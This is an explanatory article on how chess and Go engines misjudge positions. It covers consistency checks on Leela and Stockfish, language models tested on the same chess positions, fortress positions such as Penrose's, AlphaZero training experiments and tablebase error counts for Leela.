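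The researchers think this is difficult because Black has to follow the rule perfectly for a long time. Even a player who answers each threat correctly 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten threats. They do not say how large KataGo's search was, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem would disappear with more computing.

The professional Ryan Li found a different weakness in the transformer-based engine that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch. Li chose the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening, and gained a large early advantage. The engine never recovered, even with 65,536 simulations a move. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, and the engine won. Early KataGo networks had the same weakness, which Wu corrected by adding many positions from the opening to their training. Tseng and colleagues' engine had trained without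 those positions. Few amateurs could play this opening correctly either, so the loss suggests a gap in the engine's training more than a failure to understand something simple.

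## Chess positions that should be rated the same

Many pairs of chess positions must have the same value, so an engine that rates the two positions in a pair differently has misjudged at least one of them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used such pairs to test Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They wanted ways to check systems that are better than any human judge, as chess engines already are.

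Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. In general terms, the tester picks a relation P between positions that a person can verify, such as "these are the same board, rotated". If P holds, some relation Q must hold between the true values, such as "these are equal". An engine f fails the check if

P(x₁, x₂) is true but Q(f(x₁), f(x₂)) is false

for any pair of positions x₁ and x₂.

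### The four checks

The most visual check is to rotate or reflect the board. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling (a joint move of king and rook) is possible only from their starting squares. No other rule depends on the board's orientation, so a position without pawns or castling has eight equivalent versions, as *Symmetry of Chess Positions* explains. Suppose a white rook on a1 attacks a knight on a7. After a quarter turn clockwise, the rook is on a8 and still attacks the knight, which is now on g8. The pieces' other relations are also unchanged.

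Swapping the players' sides in any position, with or without pawns, leaves the player to move with the same prospects. A white rook on a1 becomes a black rook on a8, a black pawn on e5 becomes a white pawn on e4, and if it was White's turn, it is now Black's.

Another test uses forced moves. If a player's only legal move is to step the king out of check, playing that move cannot change who is winning. Leela rates a position from the point of view of the player to move, so a rating of 0.3 before the move should become −0.3 after it.

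The last check compares Leela's ratings before and after the move it recommends. If Leela rates a position at 0.6, it should rate the position after its best move at about −0.6 for the opponent. This rule is a little looser than the others because an estimate can reasonably become more certain as the game nears its end. Fluri and colleagues estimated the unavoidable change at around 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left, and did not count such small changes as failures.

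### What Leela got wrong

Leela searched each position with 400 simulations, which the researchers chose as a compromise between speed and superhuman strength. For three of the checks, they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Such games rarely reach a position without pawns, so for the rotations and reflections they generated 200,000 random boards, giving each side the same four pieces, including the king. They also switched off the features that make Leela's results vary from run to run, so randomness does not explain the differences.

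Leela rates positions on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
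| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale, the gap between an even position and one halfway to a certain win. Differences this large occurred on about 180 of the rotated or reflected boards and in fewer than 40 of the swapped positions. The comparison is slightly biased against rotations and reflections, because the researchers tried seven of them for each board and recorded the largest difference, but tried only one side swap. If the failures were spread evenly over the seven, the rate above 0.5 would be about 0.013% per comparison. The rate above 0.05 would still be about 3%, compared with 0.4% for side swaps.

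In the researchers' most extreme examples, rotating or mirroring the position changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percentage points.

The clearest mistake in a real position comes from a master game. Leela, playing Black, recommended moving a rook to e8 (Re8) and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Re8 was played, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Leela clearly misjudged Re8, but 68% may not have been too high for the original position, since Black may have had a better move. The mistake resembles the king move that lost Leela a championship game in 2021.

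Some of the smaller differences after forced and recommended moves may arise because MCTS averages its results. Fluri and colleagues took a position's rating to be the rating of its best move, which MCTS calculates by averaging all the simulations through that move. Suppose a forced move allows two replies. The search runs 160 simulations on a reply with a value of 0 for the opponent, then reaches one with a value of 0.8 and runs 240 on that. Before the forced move, the average over both replies gives a rating of −0.48. After it, the same results give the opponent's best reply a rating of 0.8. The two ratings differ by 0.32 in size, although both searches produced the same results. Rotations and side swaps avoid this problem because both searches begin at the same point in the game.

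### Why side swaps hardly ever fail

Leela's low failure rate for side swaps is very likely due to how the program represents the board. A contributor to the forum thread *Input planes for neural network* (2020) says that Leela's networks always receive the position from White's side, and that the program flips the whole position when Black is to move. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, the board used in the search works the same way and has a flag to record whether the colours have been flipped.

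When a tester swaps the sides, Leela swaps them back. The network's input consists of 112 grids of 8×8 numbers. In the code of lczerolens, a software package for studying Leela's networks, one of these grids is filled with ones when Black is to move. The swap changes only that grid, so the network's output and the search that follows are almost the same.

This makes the side swap a very weak test of Leela. The programmers built the symmetry in, so a low failure rate is little evidence of what the network learned. The remaining failures probably come from the one grid that changes. White moves first and tends to score better, so the network may have learned to treat colour as slight evidence about the result, though nobody seems to have checked this.

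Leela Chess Zero's network is described in the project's documentation as having ordinary convolutional layers followed by layers that connect every point to the output. Nothing in this design forces it to give a rotated board the same rating. The network would have to learn this from examples, and its training games contain few boards without pawns. The Go engine Leela Zero had a similar difficulty with ladders that run in different directions.

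### How much more search helps

The researchers repeated the recommended-move check with searches of different sizes.

| Simulations | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

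Going from 400 simulations to 3,200, eight times as many, reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The results roughly follow a power law, with the failure rate proportional to

n^(−k)

where n is the number of simulations. A threefold drop for eight times the search gives k = log 3 / log 8, or about 0.53, and a drop of 6.6 times gives about 0.91. Doubling the search therefore removes about 31% of the failures in the first case and 47% in the second.

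Fluri and colleagues call this slow, which is fair for a search of a few thousand simulations, but Leela can search far more. If the steeper trend continued, just under two million simulations would reduce differences above 0.25 to one position in a million. Leela's 2021 tournament hardware would take roughly 12 seconds to run that many. This is a long extrapolation from rounded figures, and some mistakes survive much larger searches. A larger search can also be consistent but wrong if it still favours the same bad move one turn later.

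More search seems to help less with rotated boards than with recommended moves. In a random sample of rotated boards at 1,600 simulations, 0.4% had differences above 0.25, compared with 0.6% at 400. The same increase in search cut the rate for recommended moves from 0.2% to 0.06%. If the researchers scored both samples of rotated boards in the same way, this suggests that search is less effective at correcting errors caused by the network's lack of symmetry.

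### Looking for failures on purpose

Random boards are an inefficient way to find rare errors, so the researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over several generations. It started with 1,000 random boards and scored each by how much Leela's rating changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It kept the boards with the largest changes, exchanged pieces between pairs of them, and made a small change to each result, such as moving a piece to another square. After at most 20 generations it started again with new boards, until it had tried 50,000 boards in total.

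With Leela at 1,600 simulations, the algorithm's first run found differences above 0.75 on 0.09% of the boards, compared with 0.01% in the random sample. The researchers' figure of up to nine times as many failures comes from this comparison. Two more runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%, and one of them found a difference above 1, which the random search never did. The algorithm found fewer small differences than the random search, and the large ones it found were probably often on variations of a few boards, so it likely found less than nine times as many separate weaknesses.

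Even with this help, more than 99% of the boards the genetic algorithm tried stayed below 0.5. The cyclic exploit, by comparison, wins most games against the engine it was trained to beat. But the genetic algorithm has a much easier task, because it looks for isolated positions without having to reach them from the start of a game against Leela, and it used far less computing.

### Stockfish and the order of moves

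Stockfish fails the same checks. Fluri and colleagues tested version 15.1 with searches of about 81,000 positions, which made it as strong as Leela at 400 simulations. Differences above 0.5 occurred on 1.8% of the rotated or reflected boards and in 0.9% of the side swaps. Stockfish looks worse than Leela partly because it gives a rating of 1 or −1 as soon as a win is likely enough, while Leela does so only for a forced checkmate. The same disagreement can therefore produce a larger difference in Stockfish.

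The researchers also tried Stockfish's older evaluation, a hand-written formula. It needed about 4.1 million positions per search to match Leela's strength. With that much search, it was more consistent than the neural version, with 0.4% of rotated boards above 0.5. When its search was cut to 81,000 positions, the rate rose to 6.9%. The extra search seems to have mattered more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation did.

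Stockfish fails on side swaps much more often than Leela, probably because of its search. The forum thread *How to understand 'perspective' in NNUE nets?* notes that networks of Stockfish's type must also give equal ratings when the colours are flipped, so the network is an unlikely cause.

Later work on Stockfish confirms this. Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues published a separate set of tests in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023), using more than 40,000 positions and a search depth of only ten half-moves. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced those results in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) and then investigated the cause.

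Stockfish saves time by abandoning a move as soon as it can show that the move is no better than one it has already examined. Which moves it skips depends on the order in which it examines them. At the start of a search, this order is largely arbitrary and depends on the squares the pieces stand on, so flipping the board changes it. Martin and colleagues altered the program to list the moves in corresponding order on both boards. At a depth of ten half-moves, this eliminated 95% of the differences in rating between random positions and their side-swapped versions, and 64% of those for positions from real games on Lichess. At depth 20, it eliminated only 10% and 5% respectively, but brought about half of the differences below 0.4 pawns.

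They also found that the failures depend heavily on which positions are tested. The earlier tests had included random positions and checkmate problems as well as real games, and on that set, searching to depth 20 instead of 10 increased the failures for side swaps. On 21,000 positions from Lichess, reflecting the board left to right almost never changed the evaluation by more than 0.3 pawns at depth 20.

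A few serious disagreements remained. In about 0.4% of the Lichess positions, Stockfish at depth 20 found a forced checkmate on one board but not on its equivalent. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, it rated White 0.66 pawns ahead on the original board, but rated the same player 2.17 pawns ahead after a side swap. The two ratings roughly agreed at depths 19 and 21, and at every depth from 25 to 30.

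Martin and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is a feature of the search and not a bug. They are right that a fix is not worthwhile, since forcing a consistent order would slow the program without making it play better. But when two equivalent positions get different ratings, at least one rating is wrong, and someone who stopped the Carlsen analysis at depth 20 would have had no warning. The practical answer is to search deeper. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, with up to 15 minutes for each, the differences always disappeared at some depth and did not come back. The four titled players the researchers interviewed all considered depth 10 inadequate, and some use depth 30 for serious work.

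### How much the failures matter

Most of the differences in Leela's ratings are too small to matter. A change of 0.05 on its scale is worth 2.5 percentage points of expected score, which few players would act on. At 400 simulations, the rating changed by more than 0.5 after only about one recommended move in 3,300. If the same rate applies in games where the engine makes 40 moves, this would happen in about one game in 80.

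Leela fails more often on rotated boards, but these positions are unlike normal chess. Their eight pieces are placed at random, so some are often already under attack, and the result may depend on a single capture. Leela had little need to learn to rate such positions. The usual tablebases stop at seven pieces, so there is no easy way to look up which of Leela's two ratings was wrong. Still, Leela's network has not fully learned that rotating the board changes nothing, which a beginner can see after learning how a rook moves.

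The more important limitation is that a wrong rating need not lead to a wrong move. An engine that overrates every move by the same amount will still choose the best one. Fluri and colleagues compared the ratings of the rotated boards but did not report whether Leela chose the corresponding move on each. That would be a natural next test, although a mismatch would not always be an error, because two different moves can both be good. Even a sharp fall in the rating after a recommended move may be harmless if every other move was just as bad. The researchers identify Re8 as a blunder but do not say how many of the other failures involved blunders.

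These checks measure something useful for people who study games with engines, because the rating itself matters to them. They are much less convincing evidence of weak play than a lost game. Nobody seems to have repeated the checks on a newer version of Leela.

### The same tests on language models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave similar pairs of positions to six general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read each position as a line of text and rated it in hundredths of a pawn. All six did far worse than the engines. When the researchers rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees, no model rated the two positions within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

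Much of this came from misreading the board. The models declined to rate a rotated position 1,367 times, and in 1,324 of these cases they said it was illegal or impossible. In 818 they claimed one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. They did better when the researchers reflected the board from left to right, which changes the text less. GPT-5.1, for example, rated 73% of those pairs within three pawns of each other.

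The figures can't be compared directly with the engines' failure rates, because Hu and colleagues left out pairs that Stockfish rated too differently. In 223 of the rotated pairs, castling was allowed in the original position but not in the rotated one, so the two positions were only approximately equivalent. The models date from 2025, and five of the six answered without a separate reasoning stage, so newer models may do considerably better.

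## Fortresses and locked positions in chess

A chess player with extra pieces usually wins, but in a fortress the weaker side holds a draw because the stronger side cannot break in. Many fortresses depend on blocked pawns, which can lock whole groups of pieces in place, so that even an extra queen makes no difference.

Such games often end by the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once both players have made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Engine software usually applies this rule automatically. A player can also claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time.

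Here is a fortress by the physicist Roger Penrose, with White to move. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's, with N for a knight.

```
8  k n b . . . . .
7  . b . p . . . .
6  p . p P b . . .
5  P . P . . . . .
4  . . . . . . p .
3  . . . . . . P p
2  . . . . . . . P
1  K . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The position is a draw even though Black is ahead by three bishops and a knight. At the usual value of three points each, that is a lead of 12 points, more than a queen is worth. A person can see why it is a draw without calculating any variations.

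All ten pawns are blocked. Black's bishops move only on light squares and White's pawns all stand on dark ones, so the bishops can never capture them. The knight has no legal move, because Black's own pawns occupy every square it could jump to. Black's king cannot leave the corner, since White's pawns guard b6 and c7, and two of the bishops are stuck there with it. Black's only free piece is the bishop on e6, and a lone bishop cannot give checkmate, so White can just move the king back and forth.

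White can't win either. If White's king captures the two black pawns on the right, Black can give up the free bishop for one of White's pawns. White can then promote the other pawn to a queen, but the queen cannot break into Black's corner because the pawns that trap Black's pieces also protect them.

Zahavy and colleagues added and removed pieces to see which changes matter.

| Change to the position | Result with best play |
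|---|---|
| None | Draw |
| Remove the bishop on e6 | White wins |
| Remove the bishop on c8 | Black wins |
| Add a black bishop on f7 | Draw |
| Add a black rook on a7 | Draw |

Without the bishop on e6, Black cannot stop White from taking the pawns on the right with the king and promoting. Removing the bishop on c8 helps Black because it gives Black's king a way out. The king steps to a7, the bishop on b7 moves to a8, and the king leaves through b7 and c8. The three positions look nearly identical, and counting pieces gives the wrong answer for two of them.

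### Why search does not find the draw

Chen (2014) explained the difficulty in *A Reminder About The Strengths And Limitations Of Chess Engines*, several years before AlphaZero. Engines mostly search forward from the current position, while people can also start from a goal and ask whether any plan could reach it. In Penrose's position, reasoning from a goal gives the answer almost at once.

Searching forward does not reveal the draw, because it is too far away. Black has eight legal moves after White's first move. If Black averages eight and White three, the number of possible lines grows 24-fold with every full move. A million simulations would cover all of them for only four moves, and a draw under the 50-move rule takes 50. AlphaZero follows promising lines much further than four moves, but it would still rarely get near the draw. Repetition could produce a draw sooner, but a side that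 evaluates its position as winning will avoid repeating it, and Black has plenty of harmless moves with the free bishop.

So the engine has to rely on its evaluation of positions along the way, and in almost all of them Black still has the extra pieces. More search does not correct an error that is the same everywhere. If the value network rated every position in the tree at 0.8 for Black, the average would be 0.8 whether the engine ran 100 simulations or 100 million.

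Before any capture, the pieces in this position can reach only about ten thousand arrangements. A person can deal with all of them at once by showing that no sequence of moves lets Black's pieces out. AlphaZero's search has to work through them line by line, as with ladders in Go, and has no step that could establish that nothing will ever change.

In 2012 the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko proposed detecting fortresses by this lack of progress. When an engine is really winning, its evaluation usually rises as it looks further ahead, because it finds ways to win more material or get closer to checkmate. In a fortress the evaluation levels off. If E(d) is the evaluation at depth d, the warning sign is that E(d) remains well above zero while

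E(d + k) − E(d)

remains close to zero as k increases. This test is easy to apply to any engine that reports an evaluation in pawns. It works less well with an estimate of winning chances, since a rating that is already 0.98 has almost no room to rise.

A very slow win could also trigger the warning. In a 1916 problem by Troitsky, which Zahavy and colleagues used in another of their tests, White has five bishops, all on dark squares, against a single pawn. Bishops on one color normally can't force checkmate, because the enemy king can stay on the other color. But here White can drive the king into the corner and make Black's own pawn block the king's escape. Engines miss the win because the sequence is so long, and an engine's evaluation may well stay flat until it finds the checkmate.

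### AlphaZero's estimates

Penrose's better-known position is more extreme. White is again to move.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, or 29 points. However, Black can move only the bishops, and all three are confined to dark squares, so they can never check a white king that stays on light squares.

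White has seven legal moves. Four move the king to a neighbouring light square and draw. The other three lose. Two of these capture a rook with a pawn, which lets Black's queen recapture and get free. The third advances the pawn from c6, where it keeps Black's king from getting out through b7.

Zahavy and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero with a relatively quick setup and tested it on both positions with a million simulations. They compared the value network's own estimate with the estimate after search.

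| Position | Correct result | Network alone | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | Draw | White wins | Draw |
| Better-known position | Draw | White wins | Black wins |

An engine that simply counted pieces would heavily favour Black in both positions, but the network favoured White, which is 29 points behind in material in the second. This looks more like an almost arbitrary output for a position far outside the network's training than a result of overvaluing material. AlphaZero's self-play games would hardly ever contain a queen and two rooks walled in like this.

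Search corrected the first estimate but replaced the second with the opposite mistake. Even the corrected estimate is only weak evidence that AlphaZero recognised the fortress. AlphaZero's evaluation is a single number, and a value near 0 can mean either a certain draw or roughly equal chances of winning and losing. Averaging positions that the network wrongly rated as won with others it wrongly rated as lost could also give a value near 0.

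The network's mistake is harmless in the first position, where White has only two legal moves and both draw. It is more dangerous in the second position, because the policy network assigned about the same prior probability to drawing and losing moves.

### The Penrose set

The researchers built a test of 53 positions called the Penrose set. It contains the two positions above with their variations, 18 blocked positions the researchers composed, and six fortress positions from earlier work. An engine rates each position from 0 to 1, where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. A rating within 0.25 of the correct value counts as right, so any rating between 0.25 and 0.75 is correct for a drawn position.

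The table gives the results after a shorter and a longer search. The conventional engines had two minutes and then 20 minutes for each position. AlphaZero, this time with the full training setup, had one million and then 100 million simulations. Crystal is a version of Stockfish by Joseph Ellis that includes code for detecting fortresses and is slower to dismiss moves that look bad.

| Engine | Shorter search | Longer search |
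|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |

These scores are even worse than they look, because 46 of the 53 positions are draws by the researchers' own solutions. A program that rated every position as a draw would score 86.8%. It would miss all seven winnable positions and be useless for anything else, but the comparison shows how strongly the engines favored one side in drawn positions.

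The difficulty is also specific to this kind of position. The same AlphaZero scored 93.7% on a set of hard tactical puzzles from Lichess when given the longer search.

With a hundred times as much search, AlphaZero got only about two more positions right. Stockfish 15 got seven or eight more with ten times as much, so a long conventional search can solve at least some of these fortresses. Crystal did nearly as well in two minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20, but when both had 20 minutes, Crystal finished just one position ahead. These figures don't show how much of Crystal's lead at two minutes came from its fortress detection and how much from its more careful search.

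The researchers also checked the positions one by one in a web version of Stockfish, which is weaker than the full program. It correctly evaluated Penrose's better-known position as a draw when only one of Black's three bishops was on the board, but as winning for Black when there were two. It was also correct when Black had one bishop and three extra pawns, but not with four. The locked part of the board was the same each time. When the researchers instead gave White many extra bishops, Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for White, although these bishops were stuck on light squares and could not break Black's dark-squared blockade.

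The researchers suspect that the engine becomes confused once the material advantage passes some threshold. This is plausible, but every piece that is free to move also adds moves for the search to examine, and some of their other examples fit this second explanation better. In the first Penrose position, adding a black rook on a7 increased Black's advantage by five points but made the draw easier for Stockfish to recognise, because the rook left the pieces in the corner with no moves. Adding a bishop that was free to move made the draw harder to recognise.

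Stockfish also made the opposite mistake. In one variation, it rated the position as a draw even though White, with a knight on b6, can win by capturing the pawns on the right with the king. Lowering the evaluation whenever the pawns are blocked is therefore not enough to fix the problem.

### Training from the positions themselves

KataGo learned a single Go problem by playing itself from that position, and Zahavy and colleagues tried something similar with AlphaZero. Half of its new training games began from the normal starting position, and the other half began from a position chosen at random from the Penrose set or from a Challenge set of 15 puzzles that usually require several correct moves. The researchers gave AlphaZero no solutions, so it had to learn which positions were draws by playing them.

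They then repeated the experiment with some of the positions held back for testing. The last column shows what a program would score by calling every position a draw.

| Positions used for training | Positions tested | AlphaZero | Always "draw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Penrose set | 3.64% | 86.8% |
| All 53 | The same 53 | 96.23% | 86.8% |
| 36 chosen at random | The other 17 | 88.24% | about 87% |
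| 36 unrelated to the better-known position | That position and its 16 variations | 11.76% | 88.2% |

AlphaZero got 15 of the 17 positions in the third row right, which the researchers interpret as good generalisation to similar positions. A program that had merely learned to rate strange locked positions as draws would be expected to score the same, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would include more positions like the pair of near-copies described earlier, in which removing one bishop changes a draw into a win or a loss.

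In the last row, AlphaZero had trained on 36 other positions, 31 of them draws, and still misjudged 15 of the 17 positions in the withheld family. So it had not even learned a general rule that locked positions tend to be drawn. What it learned depended on the particular arrangements it had played from, or at least on some feature that the withheld ones lacked.

The second row shows that AlphaZero can learn to evaluate these positions correctly if it plays from them. It scored 51 out of 53, better than the "always draw" program, so it must have got most of the decisive positions right. The researchers raised this to 100% by varying the starting value of a counter in the training games that began from puzzles. The counter, which AlphaZero's network receives, tracks the half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the game ends when it reaches 100. At first it always started at 0 in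 these games, but in the improved version it started at 20, 40, 60 or 80 in some of them.

With the fifty-move counter at 80, the draw is only 20 half-moves away, and self-play will often reach it. Once the network has learned that those positions are draws, searches from positions with lower counters can use those evaluations, and the network can gradually learn to recognise the draw even at a counter of 0.

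### The 3.64% figure

The score of 3.64% before this training is hard to reconcile with the 40.9% that AlphaZero achieved elsewhere in the same study, also with a million simulations. The scoring margin does not seem to explain the difference. The researchers sometimes used a stricter margin of 0.1 instead of 0.25, which would lower the score, but they say that their main results use 0.25, and the 3.64% is among those results.

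Training is a more likely reason. The lower figure comes from the quicker setup, which used a quarter as many positions in each training step. This made AlphaZero weaker at puzzles in general. On the Challenge set, it scored 11.8% with the quicker setup and 28.9% with the full one. That gap is much smaller than the one on the Penrose set, so training may not be the whole explanation.

Also, no whole number of correct answers out of 53 gives 3.64%, but two out of 55 does. The scores after training do fit a set of 53, so the lower figure may come from a slightly different version of the test. The 41% to 45% range is a safer estimate of how a fully trained AlphaZero does on these positions. The improvement from there to 96% is still very large, but much smaller than the improvement from 3.64%.

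Penrose has long argued that human thought is not entirely algorithmic, and that a computer therefore could not reproduce all of it. He proposed his chess position to learn what is unique about the human brain. Zahavy and colleagues' experiment shows that an ordinary learning program can evaluate the position correctly, so the position does not support his argument. People still have a clear advantage, because they can see that a position is locked without playing many games from it.

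### A team of different players

The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether several different versions of AlphaZero could solve more puzzles than one. They trained ten players within a single network, which receives an extra input that specifies which player to imitate. Together the ten played only as many training games as the ordinary AlphaZero.

Nine of them got a reward for playing differently as well as for winning. The difference was measured by where their pieces stood. For each move, the extra reward was

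(1 − (D/L)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here φ lists which piece stands on which square after the move, ψᵢ is the average of these lists over player i's games, and ψⱼ is the same average for the player most similar to i. D is the distance between the two averages, and L is a target distance. While D is smaller than L, player i earns extra reward for putting its pieces where the other player seldom does. The extra reward is zero at the target distance, and its sign changes beyond it, which makes the two players more similar again. This keeps them from becoming so different that they play badly.

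To answer a puzzle, the team runs a separate search for each player. It then picks the player with the highest value of Q minus the exploration bonus, whereas ordinary search adds the bonus. This favours a move that the player's search has examined thoroughly and rated highly.

With 100 million simulations for each position, the results on the Penrose set were as follows.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
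| Ordinary AlphaZero | 45.3% |
| The team's player without the extra reward | 50.3% |
| The team, choosing one player for each puzzle | 49.7% |
| At least one of the ten players correct | 54.7% |

Some players on the team solved both of Penrose's original positions without having trained on them, which ordinary AlphaZero did not do. The overall gain is modest, however, because the five-position improvement in the last row assumes that someone who already knows the correct answer picks the player. When the team chose the player itself, it solved only about two more positions than AlphaZero and did no better than its own player without the extra reward. Stockfish 15 and Crystal still scored higher.

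Counting a success whenever at least one of ten players is right is also generous in a test with only three possible answers. If the players' ratings varied at random, at least one would often be correct. The researchers found that their varied team solved more puzzles than repeated searches by a single player, but they made this comparison on the Lichess puzzles, not on fortresses.

The study's headline claim, that the team solves twice as many challenging puzzles, refers mainly to the Challenge set. The score on that set rose from 30% to 53.3% when a puzzle again counted as solved if one of the ten players got it right, and to 42.2% when the team chose the answer itself.

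### Leela and fortresses

Leela Chess Zero had similar trouble in a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson. As Zahavy and colleagues summarise it, Steingrimsson collected fortresses, changed them by adding or removing pieces, and tested several Leela networks on them. Even the best network did not solve every position with a million simulations.

Steingrimsson found two kinds of failure. In many cases, Leela hardly examined the right move. It did better when the search explored more widely, when several of its top moves were considered, and when it was guided through the stages of the solution. In other cases, Leela chose the right move but misjudged the resulting position. More exploration is less likely to help with these, because the search has already reached the fortress and still misjudges it. Steingrimsson suggested training a more varied set of engines, which Zahavy and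 colleagues later tested.

Newer Leela networks seem to handle fortresses better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game from the 23rd Computer Chess Championship in which Leela, using a transformer network with 190 million parameters, built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position and drew. The researchers later gave a position from this game to their largest network, with 240 million parameters, and it assigned a prior of 92.8% to the only drawing move, a king move to g7.

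This network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, so it can distinguish a probable draw from an unclear fight. Without any search, it gave 2.2% for a win, 76.3% for a draw and 21.5% for a loss. Counting a draw as half a win, that is an expected score of about 0.40, which is close enough to count as correct even under the stricter of the two margins in Zahavy and colleagues' test.

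Leela produced an even better example in April 2025, again against Stockfish. According to The Spectator Australia, Leela, playing Black, gave up its queen on move 47, and its remaining pieces then covered every square through which Stockfish's queen and rooks could enter. Stockfish spent more than 30 moves rearranging its pieces, then sacrificed a rook in its only real attempt to break through. The fortress held, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

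This is stronger evidence than a correct rating because Leela had to anticipate the fortress, accept a huge loss of material to reach it, and then defend it for another 85 moves. Stockfish had not evaluated the position as drawn, but it still won the match. Better judgment of fortresses therefore did not make Leela the stronger engine overall.

Both games attracted attention because Leela did something remarkable, so they can't be used to estimate how often it recognises a fortress. Steingrimsson's positions and the Penrose set would be a better test of the newer networks, especially the variations in which one piece changes the result.

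People also misjudge fortresses. In a 1970 game against Arshak Petrosian, László Hazai was losing with Black and offered his queen for a knight. Petrosian took it, which allowed Hazai to close the position so that White's extra queen could not get through. According to Zahavy and colleagues, Petrosian could have won by ignoring the queen and going after a weak pawn instead.

### Engines without neural networks

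Fortresses were a problem for chess engines well before AlphaZero, as Chen's 2014 post shows. Stockfish 8, which had the lowest scores on the Penrose set, has no neural network and evaluates positions with a handwritten formula. So neural networks cannot be the basic cause of the problem.

The engines all evaluate positions a limited number of moves ahead. An engine misjudges a fortress when those evaluations are wrong and the search can't reach the draw that would correct them. A formula based largely on the value of the pieces overrates pieces that can't move. AlphaZero could in principle learn that such pieces are worthless, but its training games do little to teach it that. When it trained on the Penrose positions, its evaluations became accurate without any change to how the search works.

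Engine developers could do more to detect fortresses, but a contributor to *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that this has not been worth the added complexity for Stockfish, and that a version that handled fortresses correctly would probably be slightly weaker overall. Another participant replies that the failures point to a deeper flaw, because engines judge a position piece by piece while people take in the whole. Crystal's results give some support to both views. Its special code and more careful search helped, especially when time was short, but it still misjudged more than 40% of the Penrose set.

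Fortresses are rare in ordinary games, so misjudging them has little effect on a strong engine's results. The greater danger is that an engine that evaluates its position as winning will take risks to avoid a draw. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura exploited this in 2008 against Rybka, then the top engine. He closed the position and offered sacrifices until Rybka overreached and lost.

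## Errors in chess endgames with three or four pieces

Researchers can use a tablebase to check an engine's move in every position with three or four pieces, without relying on a stronger engine or human judgement. Most fortresses have too many pieces for a tablebase to settle.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, counted a decision error whenever Leela Chess Zero's move changed the result with best play, from a win to a draw or a loss, or from a draw to a loss. By this definition, choosing a move that forces checkmate in 30 moves instead of five is not an error, because the position is still won. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, the widely used Syzygy tablebases also prioritize the quickest winning capture, pawn move or mate over the fastest checkmate, which preserves the win under the 50-move rule.

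Leela played only one move from each position, so under this definition an engine that kept every win but never made progress would get a perfect score, even though it would draw its games under the 50-move rule. Haque and colleagues do not establish how often this would happen.

### How often Leela went wrong

The test covered three endgames in which a lone king faces a king with a queen, rook or pawn, and six in which each side has a king and one other piece. The researchers excluded lost positions and those in which every legal move gives the same result, leaving about 20.7 million positions.

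*On the Road to Perfection?* compared two networks from the same training run. The strong one was the best the run had produced by May 2021, with a self-play rating of 3062 Elo. The intermediate one, rated 1717, came only 60 updates after random play. Each network played first without search, choosing the move with the highest prior probability, and then with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Haque's master's thesis of the same title (2021) gives the full counts. The following are the strong network's errors with four pieces on the board, including kings.

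| Endgame | Positions | No search | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
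| Total | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

Without search, the strong network made errors in 0.23% of these positions. With 1,600 simulations, it made an error in about one in 230,000. Each doubling of the number of simulations removed nearly two thirds of the errors, a much faster improvement than in the consistency checks on Leela's ratings. With three pieces, the strong network made five errors without search and none with search.

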